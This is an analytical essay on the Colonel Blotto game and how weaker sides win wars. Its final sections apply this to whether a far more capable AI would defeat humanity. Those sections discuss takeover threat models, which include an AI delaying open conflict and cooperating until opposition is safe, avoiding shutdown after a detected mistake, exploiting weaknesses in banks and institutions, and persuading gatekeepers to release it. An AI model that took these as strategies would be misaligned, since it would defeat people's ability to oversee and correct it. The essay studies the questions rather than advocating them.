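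Biddle's best evidence is a comparison within the war. Ukraine broke through Russian lines in 2022, but its 2023 offensive failed. In *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, Biddle attributes the difference to a change in the Russian defence. The positions that Ukraine broke through in 2022 were shallow and badly prepared. By 2023 Russia was defending in depth, with positions far behind the front line, and armies have long found such defences hard to break through. Some people instead blame drones, satellites and precision weapons for making attacks too deadly, but Biddle replies that all of these were present in both years, so their presence can't explain the difference.

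Sinai fits this argument well. Israel's tanks were much the same on 8 October and a week later, but their crews fought differently, and that was most of the change. The Egyptian army did well under its air defences, then lost heavily when it left them.

The opposing case relies on what has happened since 2023, when Biddle's comparison ends. Ukraine's monthly use of drones rose twentyfold between 2024 and 2025, and a weapon already in use can matter much more when there is more of it. Fibre-optic drones also changed what good tactics could achieve. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukraine has come to depend more on unmanned ground vehicles to supply its front line after losing trucks and cars faster than volunteers could replace them. LSE IDEAS goes further and treats the race to innovate as a distinct kind of contest that needs its own branch of the armed forces, like the one Ukraine has created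 for drones.

The two accounts agree on more than they seem to. Moving supplies by robot is both a new technology and a change in how an army operates. Both accounts also predict that a counter loses much of its value once the enemy adjusts. They differ over how much damage the counter does before then, which depends on whether the adjustment takes five days, as in Sinai, or several months.

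## How often can the side with fewer resources win?

Armies with every type of weapon still have to decide where to send them, and those decisions can form cycles even when both sides have identical weapons. The Colonel Blotto game models this decision alone. Two commanders secretly and simultaneously divide a fixed number of troops each among several battlefields. Whoever sends more troops to a field wins it, and unused troops are worth nothing. In the standard version each commander tries to win as many fields as possible, and in the majority version a commander needs more than half.

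The French mathematician Émile Borel described the Blotto game in 1921. Gross and Wagner named it in a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force, which solved the case of unequal forces on two fields. Paarporn and Marden call that solution the state of the art for the next half century in their 2026 survey, *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*. They list cyber-defence, election campaigns and advertising among the problems that researchers now model as Blotto games.

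### Why no split is safe

Suppose each commander has six troops and there are three fields. Three ways of splitting the troops form a cycle.

| Split | Beats | By winning |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 4) | (4, 0, 2) | fields 2 and 3 |
| (4, 0, 2) | (2, 4, 0) | fields 1 and 3 |
| (2, 4, 0) | (0, 2, 4) | fields 1 and 2 |

Cycles are unavoidable in Blotto with six troops and three fields because every split loses to another. The two most thinly held fields contain at most four troops between them, so an opponent with six can outnumber both. There are only 28 ways to split six troops, so a chain that keeps moving from one split to another that beats it must eventually return to a split it has already visited. Skill does not remove these cycles, which is why Blotto was the contrast case in the spinning-top study, where its clusters kept growing with strength.

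### What secrecy is worth

A commander whose split the enemy knows does best to spread the troops evenly, because any other split leaves some fields cheaper to take. With an odd number n of fields, a majority is (n + 1)/2 fields, and an even split puts 1/n of the troops on each. The enemy can therefore win the majority with just over

(n + 1)/(2n)

of the commander's resources. That is two thirds on three fields and 56% on nine, and it approaches one half as the number of fields grows. If a commander with nine troops plays (3, 3, 3), an enemy with eight wins by playing (4, 4, 0). Whole troops make the attack a little dearer than the formula suggests. Against 90 troops split evenly, 62 are enough, or 69%.

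When the fields have different values, the informed commander looks for the most valuable set of fields that the available troops can take. Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues point out in *From Battlefields to Elections* that this is the knapsack problem, the problem of packing the most valuable load into a limited space, and that computers can solve it quickly in this setting.

The next table shows the value of information in a contest over three fields where one side has just over two thirds of the other's resources and both try to win as many fields as possible.

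| Who knows the other's split | Fields the weaker side wins |
|---|---|
| The weaker side | 2 of 3 |
| Neither | 1 of 3 on average |
| The stronger side | 0 of 3 |

The stronger side wins everything if it knows the weaker side's split, because it can send slightly more troops to every field.

### Roberson's solution

The middle row of that table comes from the economist Brian Roberson, who in 2006 solved the game for unequal forces on three or more fields. Suppose there are n fields, and the weaker side has resources A and the stronger side B. If A/B is at least 2/n, the weaker side wins an average share A/(2B) of the fields. When there are at least four, a side with half its opponent's resources therefore wins a quarter of the fields on average.

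An example with eight fields, 200 tokens against 120, shows where the formula comes from.

1. The stronger side sends each field a random amount between 0 and 50 tokens, with every amount equally likely. The average is 25, which uses up all 200.
2. The weaker side leaves each field empty 40% of the time. Otherwise it also sends a random amount between 0 and 50, so its average is 15.
3. When the weaker side contests a field, both amounts come from the same range, so it wins half the time. Its share is 60% × 1/2 = 30%, which is 120/(2 × 200).

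Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Against the stronger side's mixture, each token the weaker side adds to a field, up to 50, raises its chance of winning that field by 1/50. So any split of its 120 tokens that puts at most 50 on each field wins an average of 120/50 = 2.4 fields, or 30% of them.

Abandoning fields at random gains the weaker side nothing against an opponent who plays this way, but it makes the weaker side's allocation hard to predict. If the weaker side always sent 15 tokens to each field, the stronger side could send 25 to each and win all eight. The stronger side also needs to be unpredictable, because if it always sent 25 to each field, the weaker side could send 30 to four of them and win half.

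The hard part of the solution is making the random amounts add up to exactly the right total every time. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) gives a simple method for an even number of fields and equal resources, and it also works for the stronger side in this example. The stronger side groups the eight fields into four pairs, gives each pair 50 tokens, and divides each pair's tokens at random. A relaxed version, the General Lotto game, avoids the difficulty by requiring each side to stay within its budget only on average. In that game the weaker side's share is A/(2B) at every ratio, and Paarporn and Marden consider the game an accurate approximation to Blotto with about ten fields or more.

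In Blotto itself, the weaker side does worse than A/(2B) once its resources fall below 2/n of the stronger side's. At that point the largest amount the stronger side might send to one field exceeds the weaker side's entire force. According to Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, a correction to the original paper, the weaker side's share is then

2/n − 2B/(n² × A)

as long as A/B is at least 1/(n − 1). Below that, the share falls in steps. It reaches zero when A/B is 1/n, because the stronger side can then match the weaker side's whole force on every field, and ties go to the stronger side.

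| Weaker side's resources, as a share of the stronger side's | Share of eight fields it expects to win |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 9.4% |
| 15% | 4.2% |
| 12.5% or less | 0 |

Roberson's solution assumes that commanders can divide their resources as finely as they like. The game is harder to analyse when troops can't be divided, and *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (2024) notes that nobody has a general description of the equilibria in that case. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, derives solutions for many of the missing cases. For example, if there are eight fields and the stronger side has 40 troops, the formulas cover a weaker side with at most 5 troops or at least 8, but not 6 or 7.

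Computers can find equilibria without a formula, even though there are, for example, about 89 billion ways to divide 120 whole tokens among eight fields. Behnezhad and colleagues credit Ahmadinejad and colleagues with the first algorithm whose running time stays manageable as the game grows. Paarporn and Marden list recent studies that apply reinforcement learning to versions played over many stages, where a commander can respond to earlier events.

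### Winning a share and winning the majority

A player's average share of the fields is a poor guide to their chance of winning more than half. Behnezhad and colleagues illustrate this with the US electoral college, where a candidate needs 270 of the 538 votes to win. A candidate who expects 280 votes may win 270 half the time and 290 the other half, and always become president. Another candidate with the same average may win 260 votes nine times in ten and 460 one time in ten, and usually lose.

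In Blotto with n fields, the weaker side can never win a majority if its resources are no more than (n + 1)/(2n) of the stronger side's, because the stronger side can split its troops evenly. This works even if the stronger side announces the split in advance. A side with half its opponent's resources therefore never wins the majority version, although in the standard version it wins on average a quarter of the fields if there are at least five, and 22% if there are three.

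| Number of fields | Share of the stronger side's resources that the weaker side must exceed to have any chance of a majority |
|---|---|
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 9 | 56% |
| 25 | 52% |

These are the same figures as in the discussion of secrecy. If the enemy's split is even, a side below the threshold cannot win a majority even when it knows the split. A side above the threshold always wins if it knows the split, and sometimes wins if it doesn't.

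How often the side with fewer resources wins in that last case is mostly unknown. Paarporn and Marden report that researchers have derived exact equilibrium strategies for the majority version only for three fields. With equal resources, each side can send every field a random amount between zero and two thirds of its total, provided the three amounts add up to that total. Weinstein's *Two Notes on the Blotto Game* (2012) gives a simple way to do this and some results for unequal budgets.

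Behnezhad and colleagues give algorithms for larger games, but the guarantees are loose. For games with equally valuable fields and indivisible troops, they show that if some strategy wins at least u fields with probability p, their method finds one that wins at least u/8 fields with probability p/2. If the best strategy won five of nine fields 40% of the time, the method would guarantee only one field 20% of the time, which doesn't help a player who needs five.

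### How people play Blotto

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, had 128 students play the example above, with 200 tokens against 120 on eight fields. They also tested a lottery version, in which a side's chance of winning a field equals its share of the tokens there. Each student played 15 rounds of each version. In the lottery version, each side does best by spreading its tokens evenly, so neither needs to hide its allocation.

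| Version | Weaker side's predicted share | Weaker side's actual share |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens wins the field | 30% | 29% |
| Lottery on each field | 37.5% | 36% |

The weaker side did better in the lottery, where there was no cycle to exploit, so luck on each field can help an outnumbered side more than being able to hide its plans.

In the version without luck, the students also behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Weaker players often left fields empty, while stronger players usually sent tokens to every field. Only 0.5% of the amounts were above 50 tokens. But very low and moderately high amounts were more common than in equilibrium.

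The match between predicted and actual shares doesn't show that both sides played well, because if one side plays the equilibrium mixture, the other side's share is the same for almost any split. Individual students were often predictable. When they met a different opponent each round, stronger players sent a given field exactly the same amount as in the previous round 52% of the time, and weaker players did so 36% of the time. Players were also more likely to repeat an amount that had just won.

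Chowdhury and colleagues then ran sessions in which the same two people played each other in every round and could learn each other's habits. The stronger players repeated themselves only 18% of the time and the weaker ones 24%, and the tendency to stay with a winning amount disappeared. The overall shares barely changed, probably because both sides became harder to predict. Players who varied their splits less earned less on average.

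### Weaker sides in real wars

Wars offer some evidence on whether weaker sides gain from choosing a different approach from the enemy's. Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) examined wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much stronger. It measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because powerful states have other commitments. It included a war if the stronger side still had at least five times the weaker side's power, so a side 3.2 times as large in both population and troops would just qualify.

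He divided strategies into direct ones, which try to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, which try to break its will to fight. A weaker side can defend itself directly with a conventional army or indirectly with guerrilla warfare. A stronger side can attack directly or use what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, especially against civilians.

| Approaches | Approximate number of wars | Weaker side won |
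|---|---|---|
| Same (both direct or both indirect) | 148 | 24% |
| Opposite | 22 | 63% |

The numbers of wars can be worked out from the percentages he gives for each half-century. The second group has only 22 wars, so the weaker side's true win rate there could be anywhere from about 43% to 80%. Even so, the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

If his account is right, the two sides are playing matching pennies, the game that Foster gave to language models. The stronger side wants the approaches to match and the weaker side wants them to differ, so the best replies form a cycle. If both sides could choose freely and in secret, and the win rates were the same for both kinds of match, each should choose at random. The weaker side would then win about 44% of the time. It actually won nearly 30% of the wars, because the approaches differed in only about one war in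 eight.

Weaker sides often cannot choose the approach that would suit them. Arreguín-Toft notes that armies cannot quickly replace the equipment and training for one kind of war with those for another. Guerrillas also need hiding places and a supportive population, and they have to leave their own farms and towns in the enemy's hands. About 36 of the weaker sides' 50 victories came in wars where the two sides' approaches matched.

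Several of his coding choices may exaggerate the effect of approach.

- He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. Guerrilla wars are the ones most likely to drag on, so this probably raises the weaker side's win rate in the opposite-approach group.
- When the approaches changed during a war, he used the last combination. He coded the South African War of 1899–1902 as a same-approach war because it ended with British concentration camps against Boer guerrillas. A stronger side that keeps changing its approach until something works will often finish in the category where the theory predicts victory.
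- He counted a bombing campaign as barbarism if it continued to harm civilians after reports had cast serious doubt on whether it was working. The American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 met this test. Failure therefore helped to put a campaign in the category where the theory predicts failure.
- A weaker side that collapses within weeks has no time to start a guerrilla war, so quick defeats tend to count as same-approach wars.

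Arreguín-Toft argues that his way of combining phases makes the theory harder to confirm, because a stronger side has more means to recover from a failed approach. When he counted each phase separately, the contrast was larger, with weaker sides winning 23% of same-approach phases and 78% of opposite-approach ones. He also acknowledges that many colonial and civil wars left no record of the forces or strategies used, and that even complete data would show only a correlation.

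Another explanation is that stronger sides lose because they have less at stake. Andrew Mack argued in a 1975 article that a great power's survival is rarely in question in a small war, so its public or its rival politicians eventually force it to withdraw. Arreguín-Toft objects that this does not explain why weaker sides have won more often over time. His own explanation for the trend is also limited, because the share of wars fought with opposite approaches rose from 6% in the early nineteenth century to 22% after 1950, which at his win rates would raise the weaker side's chances only from about 26% to 33%.

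The two explanations are partly compatible, because opposite-approach wars lasted longer on average (4.9 years, compared with 2.7 for same-approach wars), and a longer war gives the stronger side more time to lose interest.

### Where size takes over

If both sides have the same options and goal, a cycle can reduce the advantage of size but cannot reverse it. The stronger side can copy any mixture of plans available to the weaker side and leave its extra troops idle. It then does at least as well as an equal opponent would, so its best mixture wins at least half of what is at stake. The argument applies to any contest in which extra resources do no harm, however many cycles it contains.

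In Blotto, then, a weaker side that hides its plans wins between none and half of the fields. With n fields, the stronger side's advantage becomes complete when the ratio of the weaker side's resources to its own falls to 1/n if the goal is to win as many fields as possible, or to (n + 1)/(2n) if the goal is to win a majority. For nine fields those ratios are 11% and 56%, so a side with a third of the enemy's resources still wins some fields but can't win a majority.

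The copying argument assumes that the stronger side uses a good mixture and commits its full strength, but real armies may do neither. Arreguín-Toft's threshold allows the weaker side at most 31% of its enemy's resources, if population and troops are in the same proportion. A side with that share would never win a majority in Blotto, yet the weaker sides in his wars won nearly 30% of the time. Many of their enemies had other commitments. A side that is ten times as large as its opponent but commits 5% of its resources has half as much in the fight as an opponent that commits everything.

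The argument also fails when the two sides need different things to win. Paarporn and Marden describe a game in which a defender must hold every target and an attacker needs to take only one, as when a single weakness lets an intruder into a computer network. In equilibrium, the defender gives every target the same randomly chosen amount, while the attacker puts everything into one randomly chosen target. The table shows the attacker's chances of winning when it has half the defender's resources and each side has to stay within its budget only on average.

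| Targets to defend | Attacker's chance of taking at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |

The attacker has an advantage here because the rules let only the attacker concentrate its resources. A defender with ten targets needs ten times the attacker's resources for an even chance of holding them all.

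## What do cycles do to the claim that a far more capable AI would win?

A large enough advantage in resources wins at Colonel Blotto even if the weaker side hides its plans. Many people who worry about advanced AI make a similar claim about ability, often using chess as an example. They argue that a system far more capable than humans would win a conflict with humanity as surely as a chess master beats a beginner.

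In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He says an AI has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other advantages are enough for "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner might have to withstand every later attack.

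Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a blunter claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said superhuman AI would kill everyone if people build it with "anything remotely like modern methods".

Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) compares differences in intelligence to differences in chess skill. Mr Humman, a small-town amateur, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master rated 2400, because he thinks top players only differ in their strengths. Another character, Tessa, tells him that he would need a rating of about 2330 for those odds. He loses, then claims that nothing can be more intelligent than a person. Tessa replies that other masters might find weaknesses in the visitor's play, but "That doesn't mean you can detect his weaknesses". She expects people to be similarly unable to detect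 a superintelligence's weaknesses.

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. In games, a large gap in strength makes the result nearly certain.
2. General capability is a scale of the same kind as strength at a game.
3. A conflict between an AI and people is enough like a game.
4. So a far more capable AI would win such a conflict.

Proponents also have reasons that don't depend on games. Tessa mentions that an AI could think thousands of times faster than a person and split into a thousand copies that share what they learn. Cycles affect only the inference from "more capable" to "would win".

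### Large gaps and hidden weaknesses

Against ordinary opponents, a large gap in strength makes the result nearly certain. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the chess engine Stockfish at about 3700 and the highest rating any person has reached at 2882. By the Elo formula, Magnus Carlsen, who holds that record, would score about one point in 100 games against Stockfish, probably from two draws. This estimate is rough because the two ratings come from separate pools of players, but only a very large error would change the favourite.

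*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* makes a similar calculation for Dota 2. It puts an average player at about 2,000 rating points and the best at about 14,000, and estimates that each extra 1,500 points triples the odds that the player's team wins. The gap between them is eight such steps, which gives odds of 3^8, or 6,561 to 1. According to the essay, the real odds are probably higher, because competition removes weaknesses that opponents could exploit.

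Multiplying the odds this way assumes that differences in strength add up, and real results often violate that assumption. The best player would still be an overwhelming favourite on any plausible curve. The claim about weaknesses is harder to defend. Self-play made KataGo superhuman but left a weakness that amateurs could learn to exploit. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 and then lost ten games to one team from the public.

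A rating averages over opponents, so it can't show how a frozen policy would do against someone who knows its weakness. A hypothetical system might win 99.9% of its contests against opponents who don't know its weakness but only 10% against those who do.

| Chance that the opponent knows the weakness | System's overall chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 55.0% |

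Raising the win rate against ordinary opponents from 99.9% to 99.99% would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to any row. A developer who wants the system to win reliably would gain far more by finding the weakness or keeping opponents from finding it.

Yudkowsky's story also explains why ratings predict results so well. Tessa imagines an arrow for every chess position, pointing to whichever of two players would probably choose the better move there. About 90% of the arrows point to the stronger player, so a single overall arrow summarises them well. A commenter objects that this assumes some moves are simply better, when a move might be good against one style of player and bad against another.

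apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025), a blog post written as a sequel to the story, develops the same objection. Elite players study particular opponents, and may choose an opening that an engine rates 0.3 of a pawn worse if they expect the opponent to be unprepared. In principle, someone could memorise a line of moves that beats any engine that always replies in the same way, though finding one would be very hard. apriiori nonetheless accepts that Elo works most of the time, and is confident that an AI that "just trounces humanity" is possible in principle.

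The commenter also cites the spinning top model of Czarnecki and colleagues, and concludes that cycles are common in human life but matter less as play approaches the optimum. On this view, Mr Humman is wrong to expect them in the top tier. Another commenter replies that Mr Humman is nowhere near the top, and that skill usually outweighs style between two players picked at random. Style would matter most at elite events, where the players are nearly equal.

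Both comments describe ordinary players well, but they don't fit KataGo's losses, in which a specialist beat an opponent that was far stronger in ordinary play.

### Capability without agreed weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that general capability is not a scale like a chess rating. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Reducing that capacity to one number would require listing the types of task, weighting them, measuring a system on each and combining the results. A different list and weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different number. Without weights, there is only a partial order. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were not ranked against each other on the paper's three games.

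Bostrom's definition of superintelligence mostly avoids this problem, since a system that far exceeds people in virtually every domain ranks above them under almost any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a system is likely, because they think people will probably keep some strengths as long as an AI's design differs from the human brain's. They may be right, but those strengths might not matter in a conflict.

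The exceptions allowed by "virtually all" matter more in a contest than in a test, because an opponent can steer the contest towards them. A test covers a fixed list of tasks, so one bad result barely changes the average. KataGo outplays Kellin Pelrine in almost every Go position that normally arises, but he could bring about one of the positions it misjudges. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't discuss cycles, so the idea that uneven abilities can lead to lost contests is an inference from the Go results.

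They also warn that a bizarre error on one kind of task doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, because people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions. By the same reasoning, the amateur's wins don't show that KataGo is weak at Go.

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to define capability by success in the conflict itself. Some writers on AI risk want to watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of people at strategic action in the real world. This measure includes resources, so an AI that plans brilliantly but has only a laptop to run on and no money would not qualify. The threshold also rises as people get better AI tools, though it is unsettled whether they could stay ahead that way.

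*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. An AI with more of this ability than all of humanity would win by definition, so the essay claims that "there are no extra argument steps necessary". The difficulty is then to show that a particular AI has more of this ability than humanity. High test scores or a high win rate against typical opponents would not show this if the AI has a weakness that nobody has looked for yet.

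### How a real conflict differs from a game

Chess players start with equal forces and follow rules that neither can change. A new AI would start with far fewer resources than humanity, though skill can make up for some of that disadvantage. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* mentions that in 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, with two fewer pawns. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions it leaves open.

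Whether a hidden weakness in the AI would help people depends partly on how often the two sides meet. The adversary that beat KataGo could lose as often as necessary while it learned. People could also learn from their losses in a conflict made up of many small, survivable contests, such as a series of attempted break-ins. But if a single success by the AI is final, repetition helps the AI. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the AI has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

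The outcome also depends on who can study whom. A company with a frozen copy of its own AI can test it as many times as it likes, roughly as the Go researchers could. However, the tests have to resemble the real conflict, and nobody can rehearse a struggle for control of the world as exactly as a game of Go. The AI could learn from the vast written record of how people behave. Whichever side changes more slowly is easier to study, because practice takes longer against an opponent that may adapt.

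The consequences of a single loss may change over time. As The Spectator summarises Yudkowsky and Soares, a new superintelligence would probably need people to let it work at first. At that stage, one detected mistake could lead its operators to shut it down. If it later controlled its own power and machinery, it could survive a defeat and repair the weakness, while people might not survive theirs. Exploits would therefore help people most early on. This too is an inference, since none of these sources applies cycles to the question.

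### Replies to the argument from hidden weaknesses

A sufficiently capable agent might repair its weakness. KataGo's later networks defended against the original adversary but lost to new ones. But KataGo is a poor model of an agent that can reason about its opponents, because it could not read about its own defeats or consider why an opponent was playing so strangely. A general AI might do both, and might need only one loss to see the problem, but that would not help if the first loss led to its shutdown.

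A far more capable AI might also copy the strategy that beats it, or look for one that loses to no opponent. Such a strategy exists if both sides have the same options, but nobody has found one for large games such as chess.

The agent could also avoid the contest. Mr Humman protects his opinion of himself by not playing the town's best player for several years, but KataGo cannot do this because it must answer every move. An AI could postpone a conflict, or cooperate with people for as long as open opposition looked risky. Waiting is a disadvantage if people use the time to test or replace the system, and an AI cannot avoid a contest that people can force on it.

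Another reply is that the cyclic adversary needed about a million games against a frozen copy of KataGo to find the exploit, and nobody could fight a real AI a million times. But only one team has to do the searching. Once the adversary had found the exploit, Pelrine and other players could use it, even against other programs. An AI might be vulnerable in the same way if closely related systems are widely available.

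The best reply is that winning doesn't require being unbeatable. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but can't make progress, so Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. Beginners can see this, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search gets close enough to the point where the game ends because 50 moves have passed without a capture or pawn move. Leela does no better. Yet Stockfish beats everybody, and according to the essay, an AI with a few comparable gaps could still take over the world.

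According to a commenter on the essay, Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it does well in games between versions of the engine, and detecting these positions has historically not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. A version that handled them correctly but was slightly weaker overall would probably not be hard to build. Nine rounds of defensive training weakened KataGo's ordinary play, a similar trade-off. Selecting for average strength can therefore leave known weaknesses in place.

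Stockfish's blind spot is much less dangerous than KataGo's. An opponent has to survive against Stockfish long enough to reach a blocked position, and then only gets a draw. In Go, a program of novice strength could force KataGo into the trap in most games and win. How strong the reply is depends on whether weaknesses in a real conflict would be hard to reach, as in chess, or easy, as in Go, and there is very little evidence on that.

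An AI could also be unbeatable and still not win. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's story imagines two chess programs that never make a theoretical mistake. One chooses the moves that people find hardest to answer, and the other offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn. If chess is a draw with perfect play, the first would beat people every time and the second would only draw with them. To win a conflict, an AI would need to put pressure on its opponents, which it could do effectively despite having flaws.

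In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, who led the research on the Go exploits, prefers the phrase "typically superhuman". David Wu, KataGo's developer, calls the strongest programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Both phrases fit an AI that would usually win a conflict but could lose to a prepared opponent.

Gleave's wider concern is reliability. If researchers can't remove such weaknesses in Go, he sees little prospect of soon removing similar ones in chatbots, such as their vulnerability to prompts that get them to give out harmful information. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist who was not part of the team, says the results might superficially suggest that people will keep important advantages for some time, but he thinks the main lesson is how little we understand the systems we build. Neither presents the weaknesses as a defence for humanity,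 and they may not be one, because a flaw that lets a stranger misdirect a powerful AI can also help people who want to cause harm.

### People and institutions as slow-changing opponents

Exploits like the one found in Go could also help an AI against people. Laws, banking procedures and security rules often take months or years to change, so an AI that acts within days would face an opponent whose strategy is nearly fixed. Many organisations use the same software and similar procedures, which gives an attacker plenty of practice. A system less capable than people overall could therefore defeat an institution by finding one weakness, much as a program of novice strength beat KataGo.

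Individuals have weaknesses of their own. The Spectator describes an experiment that Yudkowsky ran in 2002, in which a person played an AI locked in a box and tried to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out. The player had two hours and nothing of value to offer, and the gatekeepers had been warned that the AI was dangerous. At least two of them opened the box. Without the number who refused, we can't tell how often persuasion works, but the successes did not require superhuman ability, since the player was an ordinary human.

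If this is right, an AI could become dangerous before it is far more capable than people, or even before it equals them on average. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* comes close to this claim when it argues that an AI need not beat people at every task to take over. Neither it nor The Spectator mentions cycles, and the inference rests on the cycle between KataGo, its adversary and the novice.

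The limits on human attackers also apply to an AI. It would usually need several attempts to find the weakness, and a failed attempt can alert its targets, who may then change their procedures. Breaking into one bank would also not come close to giving it a decisive strategic advantage. But destruction could require much less than domination, and an AI that can be defeated may still do enormous damage first.

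### When several AI systems form a cycle

Cycles among AI systems could prevent any one of them from dominating, because every member of a cycle loses to another member and so has no decisive strategic advantage while the others remain active. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If A destroys B, it removes the only system that could stop C from defeating A. A therefore has a reason to leave B alone, and B has the same reason to leave C alone, as C does with A. None of the writers above makes this argument, which follows from the definition of a cycle and the assumption that a victory removes the loser.

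A cycle among three AI systems gives only fragile protection against one of them winning. Two could join forces against the third, and the guarantee that some strategy loses to nobody applies only to two-player zero-sum games. A system could also break the cycle by copying the strategy that beats it or by fixing its own weakness. If each system beats the next only 51% of the time, the threat of retaliation is too weak to deter anyone.

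Such cycles may also be uncommon. Cebra and Strang showed that similar competitors tend to fall into a consistent ranking, and AI companies train their leading models in broadly similar ways. The average margins in the nine-model card-game tournament contained no cycles. But those models were not trained to beat one another, and a company that trained specialists to do so might produce more cycles, as DeepMind did with its exploiters.

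A stable cycle would stop one AI from controlling everything, but people could still lose control of events to several AI systems or suffer from the fighting between them.
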